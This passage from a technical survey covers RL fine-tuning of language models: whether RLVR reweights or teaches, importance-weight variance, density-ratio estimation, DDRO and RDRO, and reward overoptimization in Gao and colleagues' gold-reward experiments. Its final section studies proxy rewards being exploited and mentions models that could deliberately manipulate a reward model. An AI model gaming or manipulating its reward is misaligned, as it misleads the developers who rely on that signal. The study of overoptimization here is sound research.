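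| Source | Model after RLVR | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change with many attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 at $k = 128$ |
| Yang | ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 at $k = 128$ |
| Yang | AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 at $k = 128$ |
| Yang | Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 at $k = 128$ |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2, 1B | +3.3 | +2.4 at $k = 256$ |
| *What Broke &amp; Why* | Qwen3, 14B | +2.1 | −3.4 at $k = 64$ |

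Yang's tests statistically supported only the losses of DeepScaleR and ProRL. Qwen3's drop from 0.667 before training to 0.633 after could be a single problem, since those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30. Bangera and Gupta interpret their result as reweighting because the base model already solved 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts. That is reasonable for those problems, but the rise to 96.9% can't by itself show that nothing new was learned.

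The losses in Yang's data are also concentrated. ProRL solved 11 problems that its base model had missed in 128 attempts and lost 33 that the base model had solved. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished their reasoning and repeated the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

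Other work suggests a mixture of reweighting, learning and forgetting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model could solve all 29 problems that training had apparently fixed when given 64 attempts at each. Much longer training did improve reasoning modestly. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that models rely mostly on features they already had and improve most on easy problems. Training on hard problems can increase the range of problems a model solves, but the model then forgets how to solve some easier ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems lost were ones the base model solved only occasionally, but it tested only one model family.

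On this evidence, most of RLVR's gains come from reweighting the base model's outputs, but the base model's measured pass@k isn't a strict upper limit on what the trained model can achieve. The models in these tests are small by the standards of late 2026, so reweighting may account for a different share of the gains in the largest training runs.

Data from outside the model extend its range more reliably. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model outperformed its base model at every $k$ they tested. Yang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. The four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. The copy fine-tuned on reference solutions had solved 24 more than the base model. In a controlled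 setting, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could make a model favor the better of two reasoning strategies if the fine-tuning data had contained both, but a model fine-tuned on only one strategy did not acquire the other.

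## Why the variance of the ratio explodes

A density ratio can be defined for every response and still be useless in calculations. If a few rare responses have very large ratios, an average computed from samples depends mostly on how many of those responses were sampled, and this problem grows exponentially with the length of the text.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses responses from one model to estimate averages under another. To estimate the average of a quantity $g$ under the tuned model, draw $n$ responses from the reference model, multiply each value of $g$ by the response's density ratio, and average:

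$$\hat I_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,g(y_i).$$

The estimate is right on average, but its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat I_n) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(y)^2 g(y)^2\big] - I^2\Big),$$

where $I$ is the true average. If $g$ is 1 for every response, $I$ is 1 and the variance is the mean squared ratio minus 1, divided by $n$. The mean squared ratio equals the coverage coefficient, because one of the two factors of $w$ turns an average under the reference model into an average under the tuned one:

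$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w(y)\big] = C^{\pi}.$$

For the ideal tuned model in the toy case, the coefficient is 5.4 at $\beta = 1$ and 63 at $\beta = 0.5$. D contributes 4.3 of the 5.4 and almost all of the 63.

The $\beta = 0.5$ model answers D 79% of the time. Suppose we want to estimate that rate using responses from the reference model. A sample of ten usually contains no D, which makes the estimate zero. If it contains one D, the estimate is 7.9, which is impossible for a probability. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 9,900 responses from the reference model, or 26 from the tuned model.

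A common rule of thumb is that the effective sample size is $n$ divided by the coverage coefficient, which here gives about 16 for 1,000 reference responses. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a sample much larger than the mean squared ratio guarantees accurate averages for any bounded quantity.

The coverage coefficient also limits how useful a reward model is. If the reward model's squared error averages $\varepsilon^2$ over the reference model's responses, its average error on the tuned model's responses is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$. In the toy case the proxy reward is wrong only on D, by 4, so $\varepsilon^2 = 0.16$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the bound is 3.181 and the actual average error is 3.176. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method of choosing responses can avoid this kind of loss in general. For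 every method, there is a reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$ that makes the method fall short of some target model, with coverage coefficient at most $C$, by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

### Growth with length

The ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios $r_t$. Each token ratio averages exactly 1 over the reference model's next tokens, so the variance comes entirely from the spread around 1. If the token ratios are independent and each has mean square $1 + \delta$, then

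$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(y)^2\big] = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r_t^2\big] = (1+\delta)^T.$$

Chen and colleagues give this formula in their survey of sequence ratios. Doubling the length of a response squares the mean squared ratio. With $\delta = 0.01$, a token's probability typically changes by about 10%, and the mean squared ratio is 7.3 for a 200-token response, about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens and more than $10^{43}$ for 10,000 tokens, which is a normal length for a reasoning model's output.

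The growth doesn't require tokens to be independent, and in real text they aren't. If each token ratio has a mean square of at least $1 + \delta$ after every possible preceding text, the mean square of the ratio for a sequence of $T$ tokens is at least $(1+\delta)^T$. The number of positions that tuning changes matters more than the length of the sequence. If tuning changes the probabilities at only 50 of 1,000 positions, and the mean square at each of those is 1.01, the mean square for the whole sequence is $1.01^{50}$, or about 1.6.

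When rewards are between 0 and 1, the ideal tuned model's density ratios are at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so its coverage coefficient can't exceed that value either, however long the output is. A network in training has no such limit, because its updates also change many token probabilities that have nothing to do with the reward. These changes add variance without increasing the reward.

### How many samples are enough

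The variance overstates the number of samples needed because it is dominated by responses so rare that an estimate is usually accurate without them. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ samples are necessary and sufficient, provided the log ratio stays close to its average over the tuned model's responses. That average is the KL divergence, so a typical response from the tuned model is about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ times less likely under the reference model, and it takes about that many draws from the reference model to see similar responses.

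More exactly, write $L$ for the KL divergence. With $n = e^{L+t}$ samples, the expected absolute error is at most

$$\|g\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log w(y) > L + t/2\big)}\right),$$

where $\|g\|$ is the root mean square of $g$ under the tuned model. With $e^{L-t}$ samples and a large $t$, the average weight, which should be 1, usually comes out too low.

For example, suppose each of 100 tokens is one of two words. The reference model picks them with equal probability, and the tuned model picks the first one 70% of the time. The mean squared ratio is $1.16^{100}$, or 2.8 million. The KL divergence is 8.2, so the required sample size under the theorem is only about 3,700. That figure is uncertain by a factor of about 50 in either direction because the log ratio varies between responses.

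The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with length, because each token that tuning changes adds to the KL divergence. In the example with $\delta = 0.01$, the KL divergence is about 0.005 per token, which means roughly 150 samples at 1,000 tokens but $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, at 10,000. Matrenok and colleagues used the variance to calculate that estimating the normalizer at $\beta = 0.1$ would take $e^{100}$ samples. The KL divergence in their example is 50, so $e^{50}$ would be closer to the number needed, but that is still too many to draw in practice.

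Rare behaviour is harder to estimate. Suppose we want to estimate how often a tuned model gives some harmful answer, to within a few percent of the true rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant KL divergence is that of the tuned model conditioned on giving such an answer. If the harmful answers have typical density ratios and make up one response in a thousand, the estimate needs about a thousand times as many samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sharpens this result into a single necessary and sufficient condition.

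It is hard to tell from a sample that it is too small. At $\beta = 0.5$, a toy sample that misses D has weights between 0.03 and 1.5, so its measured variance is small and the estimate looks precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis found the same problem in an equivalent of the two-word example, where the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small while the estimate was far off. They suggest checking what share of the total weight comes from the heaviest draw, and trusting the estimate only if that share is very small, say 1%.

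Their check can also miss a problem, as they point out. Suppose a tuned model gives one odd response half the time and otherwise copies a reference model that almost never gives it. If a sample from the reference model doesn't include the odd response, every weight is about one half, so no single response dominates. With language models the ratios are exact, so an average weight of one half instead of 1 would show that the sample is missing something, though not what.

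### When a classifier has to learn the ratio

The problem is worse when the ratio is unknown, as with the ratio of good to bad responses, and a classifier must learn it from samples. If the two distributions are far apart, the classifier can distinguish their samples almost perfectly while getting the ratio badly wrong. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this failure the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*.

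Their simplest example has two bell curves with the same centre, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other a million times narrower. They trained a classifier of exactly the right form, with a single unknown parameter, on 10,000 samples, and the best fit was still far from the true ratio. Usually none of the samples from the wide curve lands inside the narrow one, so very different ratios separate the samples equally well. If a classifier gives a correctly labelled point a ratio of 22,000, its loss at that point is 0.00005. Raising the ratio to 485 million lowers the loss by less than 0.00005, so there is little basis in the data for choosing between the two ratios.

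Rhodes and colleagues usually saw the problem once the KL divergence exceeded about 20. This threshold is rough, since the bell-curve example has the problem at a divergence of 13.3. Over 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 20. Collecting more data is an inefficient fix, because the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

Flexible models can fail even when the true ratio is small. The losses for density-ratio estimation contain one average over the numerator's samples and another over the denominator's. A deep network can lower the loss by making its output large at the numerator's training points and small at the denominator's, even if the two sets come from the same distribution. Kato and Teshima (2020) call this train-loss hacking in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*. For example, KLIEP's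 loss is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}[\log r]$. If the distributions are identical, the correct answer is $r = 1$, with a loss of 1. A network that outputs a million at the numerator's points and nearly 0 at the denominator's has a loss of about −14, and the loss can go lower without limit. Preference losses built on KLIEP or LSIF have the same weakness when each pair has only one verdict.

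Capping the network's output doesn't solve the problem, because the output then sticks to the cap. Kato and Teshima instead assume a known upper bound on the true ratio and choose a constant $c$ smaller than one over that bound. The denominator's density minus $c$ times the numerator's is then never negative, so part of the loss can't be negative with unlimited data. When that part goes negative on the training sample, they set it to zero. In their experiments this worked well even with a fairly loose bound. The correction doesn't rule out overfitting, though, because in the least-squares version, a network flexible enough to treat every training point separately still minimizes the corrected loss by outputting $1/c$ at each numerator point and 0 at each denominator point.

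### What the usual remedies cost

Rhodes and colleagues cross the chasm in steps. They construct intermediate distributions, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair and multiply the resulting ratios:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_m} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}.$$

With three evenly spaced intermediate curves in the bell-curve example, each step has a KL divergence of only about 3. But the estimated ratios are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Each classifier also trains only on samples from its own pair, but has to give a sensible ratio for inputs from anywhere in the chain. Rhodes and colleagues found no harm from this mismatch but said it needed more study. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the chain with a single multi-class classifier.

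We can also do preference tuning in steps, drawing fresh samples from each partly tuned model. In the toy case, moving from the reference model to the $\beta = 0.5$ model in one step has a coverage coefficient of 63. If we first tune to $\beta = 1$ and sample again from that model, the two steps have coefficients of 5.4 and 3.1. The extra step requires new samples and new labels, and the final model is as far from the reference model as it would be after a single step.

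Clipping, which takes less computation, replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. With a limit of 10, the mean squared weight in the toy case at $\beta = 0.5$ falls from 63 to 1.2, but the estimated probability of D averages 0.10 instead of 0.79. More samples won't correct that error, because the clipped estimate converges to the wrong value.

Reinforcement learning needs weights because developers often take several training steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the model differs from the copy that wrote them. The ratio here is the current model's probability divided by that older copy's, so it is usually much closer to 1 than the ratio to the reference model. It still grows with length. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, compare four possible weights for a token's contribution to the update. The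 variances below are for the 500th token of a 1,000-token response, with independent token ratios and $\delta = 0.01$:

| Weight for token $t$ | Method | Corrects the mismatch exactly? | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of that token alone | GRPO | No | 0.01 |
| Product over the whole response | Full importance weighting | Yes | 21,000 |
| Geometric mean over the whole response | GSPO | No | 0.00001 |
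| Product up to token $t$ | CTPO | Yes, under a condition | 144 |

GRPO's token weights don't account for how likely the current model is to write the preceding text. If an opening has become ten times as likely, the tokens after it get the same weight as before. *VESPO* (2026) describes token weights as a first-order approximation to the full product, which is accurate when the two models are close.

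Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) takes the $T$-th root of the full product, so a 1,000-token response that has become 1,000 times as likely gets a weight of only 1.007, and most of the correction disappears. According to *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), GSPO's clipping limits are around $10^{-4}$, compared with $10^{-1}$ for GRPO, because geometric means cluster more tightly as responses get longer.

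Zhang and colleagues' Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO) leaves out the ratios of tokens after position $t$, which average 1 and only add noise. It also widens the clipping range in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, to match the spread of the log weight. In tests on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, CTPO had the best average score. However, the proof that its weight is correct requires a token-level measure of success that depends only on the text up to that token. Zhang and colleagues instead use the reward for the complete response, which also depends on later tokens that the older model wrote, so the proof doesn't cover the method they ran.

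Most methods combine a choice of weight with some form of clipping. PPO stops learning from a token once its ratio has moved too far in the rewarded direction. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) finds that this clipping lowers the variance of the updates but shifts their average. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) compares its method with several alternatives, including CISPO, which limits a token's weight but keeps learning from it, and masked sequence sampling, which either discards a response or uses its full ratio. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats a mild bias as harmless compared with the variance. That seems reasonable when the model has moved only a few steps, but less so when it trains on old data.

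### Relative density ratio optimization

DDRO, which learns from separate good and bad responses, also has a variance problem. Higuchi and Suzuki saw gradient spikes when they trained with the loss that their theory supports. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the ratio of the bad-response density to the good-response density, $p^-/p^+$, which has no upper limit. The ratio is very large for a response that is common among the bad examples and almost absent from the good ones.

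A more specific cause may lie in the logistic loss. With equal shares of good and bad responses, the loss for a bad response is $\log 2 - \log(2 - w)$, and its slope with respect to $\log w$ is $w/(2-w)$. The slope is close to zero when the model rarely gives the response, which is also when the model's estimate of $p^-/p^+$ is very large. The slope grows without bound as $w$ approaches 2, and above 2 the loss is undefined. A 200-token response reaches $w = 2$ if the probability of each token rises by just 0.35%, which can easily happen to a bad response that shares much of its wording with a good one.

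Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO) has the same target as DDRO and makes the same mixture assumption, with $\alpha$ in place of $t$ for the share of good responses. But it fits a different ratio:

$$w^*(y) = \frac{p^+(y)}{\alpha\,p^+(y) + (1-\alpha)\,p^-(y)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The cap follows because the denominator is never smaller than $\alpha\,p^+(y)$. Under the mixture assumption the denominator is the reference model, so $w^*$ is simply the ideal tuned model's density ratio. RDRO fits it with logistic regression between good responses and the reference model's responses. The labelled data stand in for the latter, with weight $\alpha$ on the good ones and $1-\alpha$ on the bad ones. The loss is

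$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[(1+\alpha)\log(1+w) - \log w\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[(1-\alpha)\log(1+w)\big].$$

The gradient of this loss is an average of the gradients of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, multiplied by the coefficients

$$c^+ = (1+\alpha)\frac{w}{1+w} - 1, \qquad c^- = (1-\alpha)\frac{w}{1+w}$$

for good and bad responses. A negative coefficient raises the response's probability and a positive one lowers it. The good coefficient stays between $-1$ and $\alpha$ and the bad one between 0 and $1-\alpha$, so no single example can dominate through its ratio. Gradient clipping, by contrast, shortens the combined update after one example has already determined its direction. The gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ can still be large for long responses, and Takahashi and colleagues keep gradient clipping for that reason.

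Here are the coefficients at $\alpha = 0.5$, with the smoothed loss that Higuchi and Suzuki used in their experiments for comparison:

| Ratio $w$ | Good, DDRO | Good, smoothed DDRO | Good, RDRO | Bad, DDRO | Bad, smoothed DDRO | Bad, RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.86 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | −1 | −0.49 | −0.02 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
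| 1.99 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.002 | 199 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.67 | 0.20 | undefined | undefined | 0.40 |

Smoothing removes the spike, but it also makes the push on good responses stronger as they become more likely. With RDRO, the push instead fades to zero at $w = 1/\alpha$ and then reverses. Even a model that overfits completely only multiplies the probability of each good training response by $1/\alpha$, which limits the damage from train-loss hacking. However, the loss doesn't prevent the probability of an unlabelled response from growing by more than this factor.

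Takahashi and colleagues tested RDRO on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. UF-G has about 16,000 UltraFeedback responses, 39% of them good, and most of its prompts come with only a good or only a bad response. MIX-14K has 13,500 responses and one of each kind for every prompt. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

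| Data | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Pairs from the same source as MIX-14K | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

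RDRO did best on UF-G, with statistically significant gains for both Llama models, but on MIX-14K it was about level with DDRO. DPO, which also uses information about which responses belong together, was clearly better on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama ones. The significance tests compare training runs on the same 805 prompts, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which is roughly one percentage point at these win rates. KTO's results are hard to interpret because it easily beat DDRO on AlpacaEval in Higuchi and Suzuki's tests, which used ten times the learning rate for KTO that was used here.

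After training on UF-G, the Llama 8B model scored 70% with RDRO, 62% with DDRO and 19% with KTO on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. RDRO also beat DDRO on UF-G for every value of $\alpha$ that Takahashi and colleagues tried. During training, RDRO's gradients were sometimes larger than those of smoothed DDRO, but its log ratios moved less in both directions, which is consistent with the coefficients.

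### What the error bounds mean for long responses

Both methods come with a theorem about the trained model $\hat p$. The theorems limit the average squared error $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^+}[(\hat p(y) - p^+(y))^2]$, and if the network can represent $p^+$ exactly, the limits are

$$\text{DDRO: } \frac{8(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 m_+^2\,\mu}\,K'\,(\mathcal{R}_N + \mathcal{R}_M), \qquad \text{RDRO: } \frac{8}{\alpha\mu}\,K\,\big(\alpha\mathcal{R}_N + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{R}_M\big).$$

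$N$ and $M$ are the numbers of good and bad responses. $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures the flexibility of the network and usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. $K$ and $K'$ measure how steep the loss is, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the function $h$ that defines the loss. The important difference is $m_+$, the smallest probability of any response that $p^+$ can produce. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.8 per token has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, so $1/m_+^2$ is at least $6 \times 10^{38}$. Takahashi and colleagues therefore call RDRO's guarantee significantly tighter.

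Most of that gap comes from an avoidable step in the DDRO proof. To bound $\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\hat p\,p^+)$ from below, the proof replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\alpha\,p^+$, which is valid, and then replaces that $p^+$ with its minimum $m_+$. If the proof kept $\alpha\,p^+$, $p^+$ would cancel and $m_+$ would disappear from the theorem. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the leading factor would then be $8/\mu$, compared with $16/\mu$ for RDRO. RDRO would still have an advantage in the steepness constant, because its target ratio is capped.

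Neither bound is informative for long responses. Suppose the untuned model and the ideal one both give every preferred response a probability below $4 \times 10^{-20}$. The untuned model's squared error is then below $2 \times 10^{-39}$, and so is the error of a model that never gives a preferred response. With 10,000 examples, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.01, and these two models both satisfy a bound of that size. At that rate, excluding either one would take more than $10^{77}$ examples.

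The RDRO proof includes an intermediate bound on the squared error of the ratio, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w - w^*)^2]$, that is more useful than the final result. The proof then converts ratios to probabilities by multiplying the squared error by $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2$, and replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2$ with 1, which discards a factor of about $10^{-39}$ for the 200-token response.

The toy case with noisy approval shows why the ratio is the better measure. The untuned model has a ratio of 1 everywhere, so its squared ratio error is the ideal model's coverage coefficient minus 1, which is 0.16. Its squared probability error is 0.018. If we replace each of the four responses with a billion equally likely rewordings that judges rate the same, the ratio error is still 0.16, but the probability error drops to about $2 \times 10^{-20}$, even though the model is no better.

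A guarantee about ratios would need more careful constants. For the logistic loss, the curvature is $1/(w(1+w))$, which approaches zero as $w$ grows, so $\mu$ is positive only if the model's ratios stay below some limit. Higuchi and Suzuki explicitly assume a bounded range, whereas RDRO's cap applies to the target and not to the model in training. Both proofs also measure the network's flexibility by the probabilities it can produce, but the losses depend on ratios. Converting probabilities to ratios means dividing by the reference model's tiny probabilities, so a correct flexibility term for ratios could be very large for long text.

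## How optimizing an estimated reward goes wrong

A reward model is least accurate on responses that few comparisons cover. Exponential reweighting moves probability towards the highest-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high. Together these cause overoptimization, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

### From estimation errors to a falling true reward

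Suppose judges compare 1,000 random pairs from the toy reference model. A appears in about 840 of the pairs and D in about 20, so D's fitted reward has a standard error of roughly 0.5, even if we know the other rewards. With only 50 pairs, D appears about once. Under the true rewards, D loses about 60% of its comparisons, but if it appears once and wins, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as D's reward rises, so the best-fitting reward is infinite. The score of a response that never appears depends entirely on how the reward model generalizes.

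Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r = r + \epsilon$. The weight of a response then splits into two factors:

$$e^{\hat r/\beta} = e^{r/\beta}\; e^{\epsilon/\beta}.$$

Overestimating a response's reward by 0.5 multiplies the response's weight by 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and by 148 at $\beta = 0.1$. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a reward model overrates half of a set of equally good, equally likely responses by 0.5 and underrates the other half by 0.5, its average error is zero, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the overrated half gets 99.995% of the set's probability.

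In the toy case the proxy is wrong only about D, which it overrates by 4:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 1.79 | 2.56 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 4.58 | 3.99 | 0.01 | 0.997 |

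The true reward rises at first because the proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, and most of the early movement is from A to the other two. Later, D takes probability from all three. The turning point follows from differentiating the closed-form solution. With $s = 1/\beta$,

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = \operatorname{Var}(\hat r), \qquad \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \operatorname{Cov}(r, \hat r),$$

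where the averages are over the tuned model's responses at that value of $s$. A variance is never negative, so the average proxy reward can't fall as $\beta$ shrinks. The true reward rises only while it correlates positively with the proxy among the responses that the tuned model now gives. In the toy case the covariance is 0.41 under the reference model, about zero near $\beta = 1$ and −0.54 at $\beta = 0.5$. A reward model can therefore do well on the reference model's responses and still be a bad guide after tuning.

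Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, observed this loss of accuracy during training. They measured how often a proxy preference model agreed with the larger model that had labelled its training data. The two agreed less often on pairs that the tuned model wrote at later stages, as it drifted away from the original data.

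### The gold-reward experiments

In real RLHF nobody can observe the true-reward column of the table. To get around this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

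They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against each proxy. They did this both by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-n sampling. The gold score typically rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and the gold score set to zero for the untuned model, two formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

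The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ by method and may also depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast the gold score rises with distance, and $b$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several, so the good fit alone is weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (a KL divergence of about 6) and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (a divergence of about 10). The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

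Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

In an invented example, $a = 1$ for both methods, and $b$ is 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of 20. Best-of-n has lost its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times the value at its peak, and reinforcement learning has lost its whole gain at 7.4 times the value at its own peak.

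If a better proxy halves $b$, the distance at which best-of-n peaks doubles, but the peak for reinforcement learning moves from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 55$, a KL divergence of about 3,000. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore put the predicted peak of a reinforcement-learning run far from the true one.

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of $a$ for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More comparisons also helped, but the pattern was less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not change it.

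A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from tuning. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. At best, this suggests that the size of the tuned model matters less than one might expect, since only two sizes were compared.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimized, because it includes changes in the model's probabilities that have nothing to do with the reward.

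### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In one set of experiments they varied the penalty, using a tuned model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score. Training with a penalty followed the same curve of gold score against KL and settled at an earlier point on it, much like stopping an unpenalized run early.

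The closed-form solution explains why the proxy score rises. Among all models at a given KL divergence, the exponentially reweighted one has the highest average proxy reward, so a penalty that steers training towards it should raise that score. The derivation doesn't involve the gold reward. Choosing $\beta$ therefore amounts to choosing a stopping point, and a developer who can't see the gold curve doesn't know which stopping point is best.

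This result comes from one experimental setup, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far the model moves in each update, which slows the growth of the KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

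### Why the gold score falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary noise explains why the gold score lags behind the proxy, but not why it falls. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both follow normal distributions. If we select responses whose proxy score is 1 above average, their gold reward is on average higher by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

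When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. The other half comes from selecting outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. The true reward still rises with the proxy score, however hard we select.

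They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

Uneven errors can make average true quality fall as the proxy score rises, even when the errors average zero everywhere. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. A reward model scores 99% of responses exactly, but the other 1% are unlike anything in its training data, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 10. Responses with a proxy score of 3 have an average true quality of 2.8, because nearly all of them come from the accurately scored group. At a proxy score of 4 the average drops to 1.1, and at 5 it is only 0.07, because almost all responses with that score come from the inaccurately scored group. Errors with heavy tails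 make this problem worse, and can make a KL penalty completely ineffective.

The gold-reward design leaves out the error in human judgments, which are themselves a proxy for quality because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. In real RLHF, the true reward may therefore peak earlier than these experiments suggest. Gao and colleagues also expected their formulas to fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

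### The same curve without a reward model

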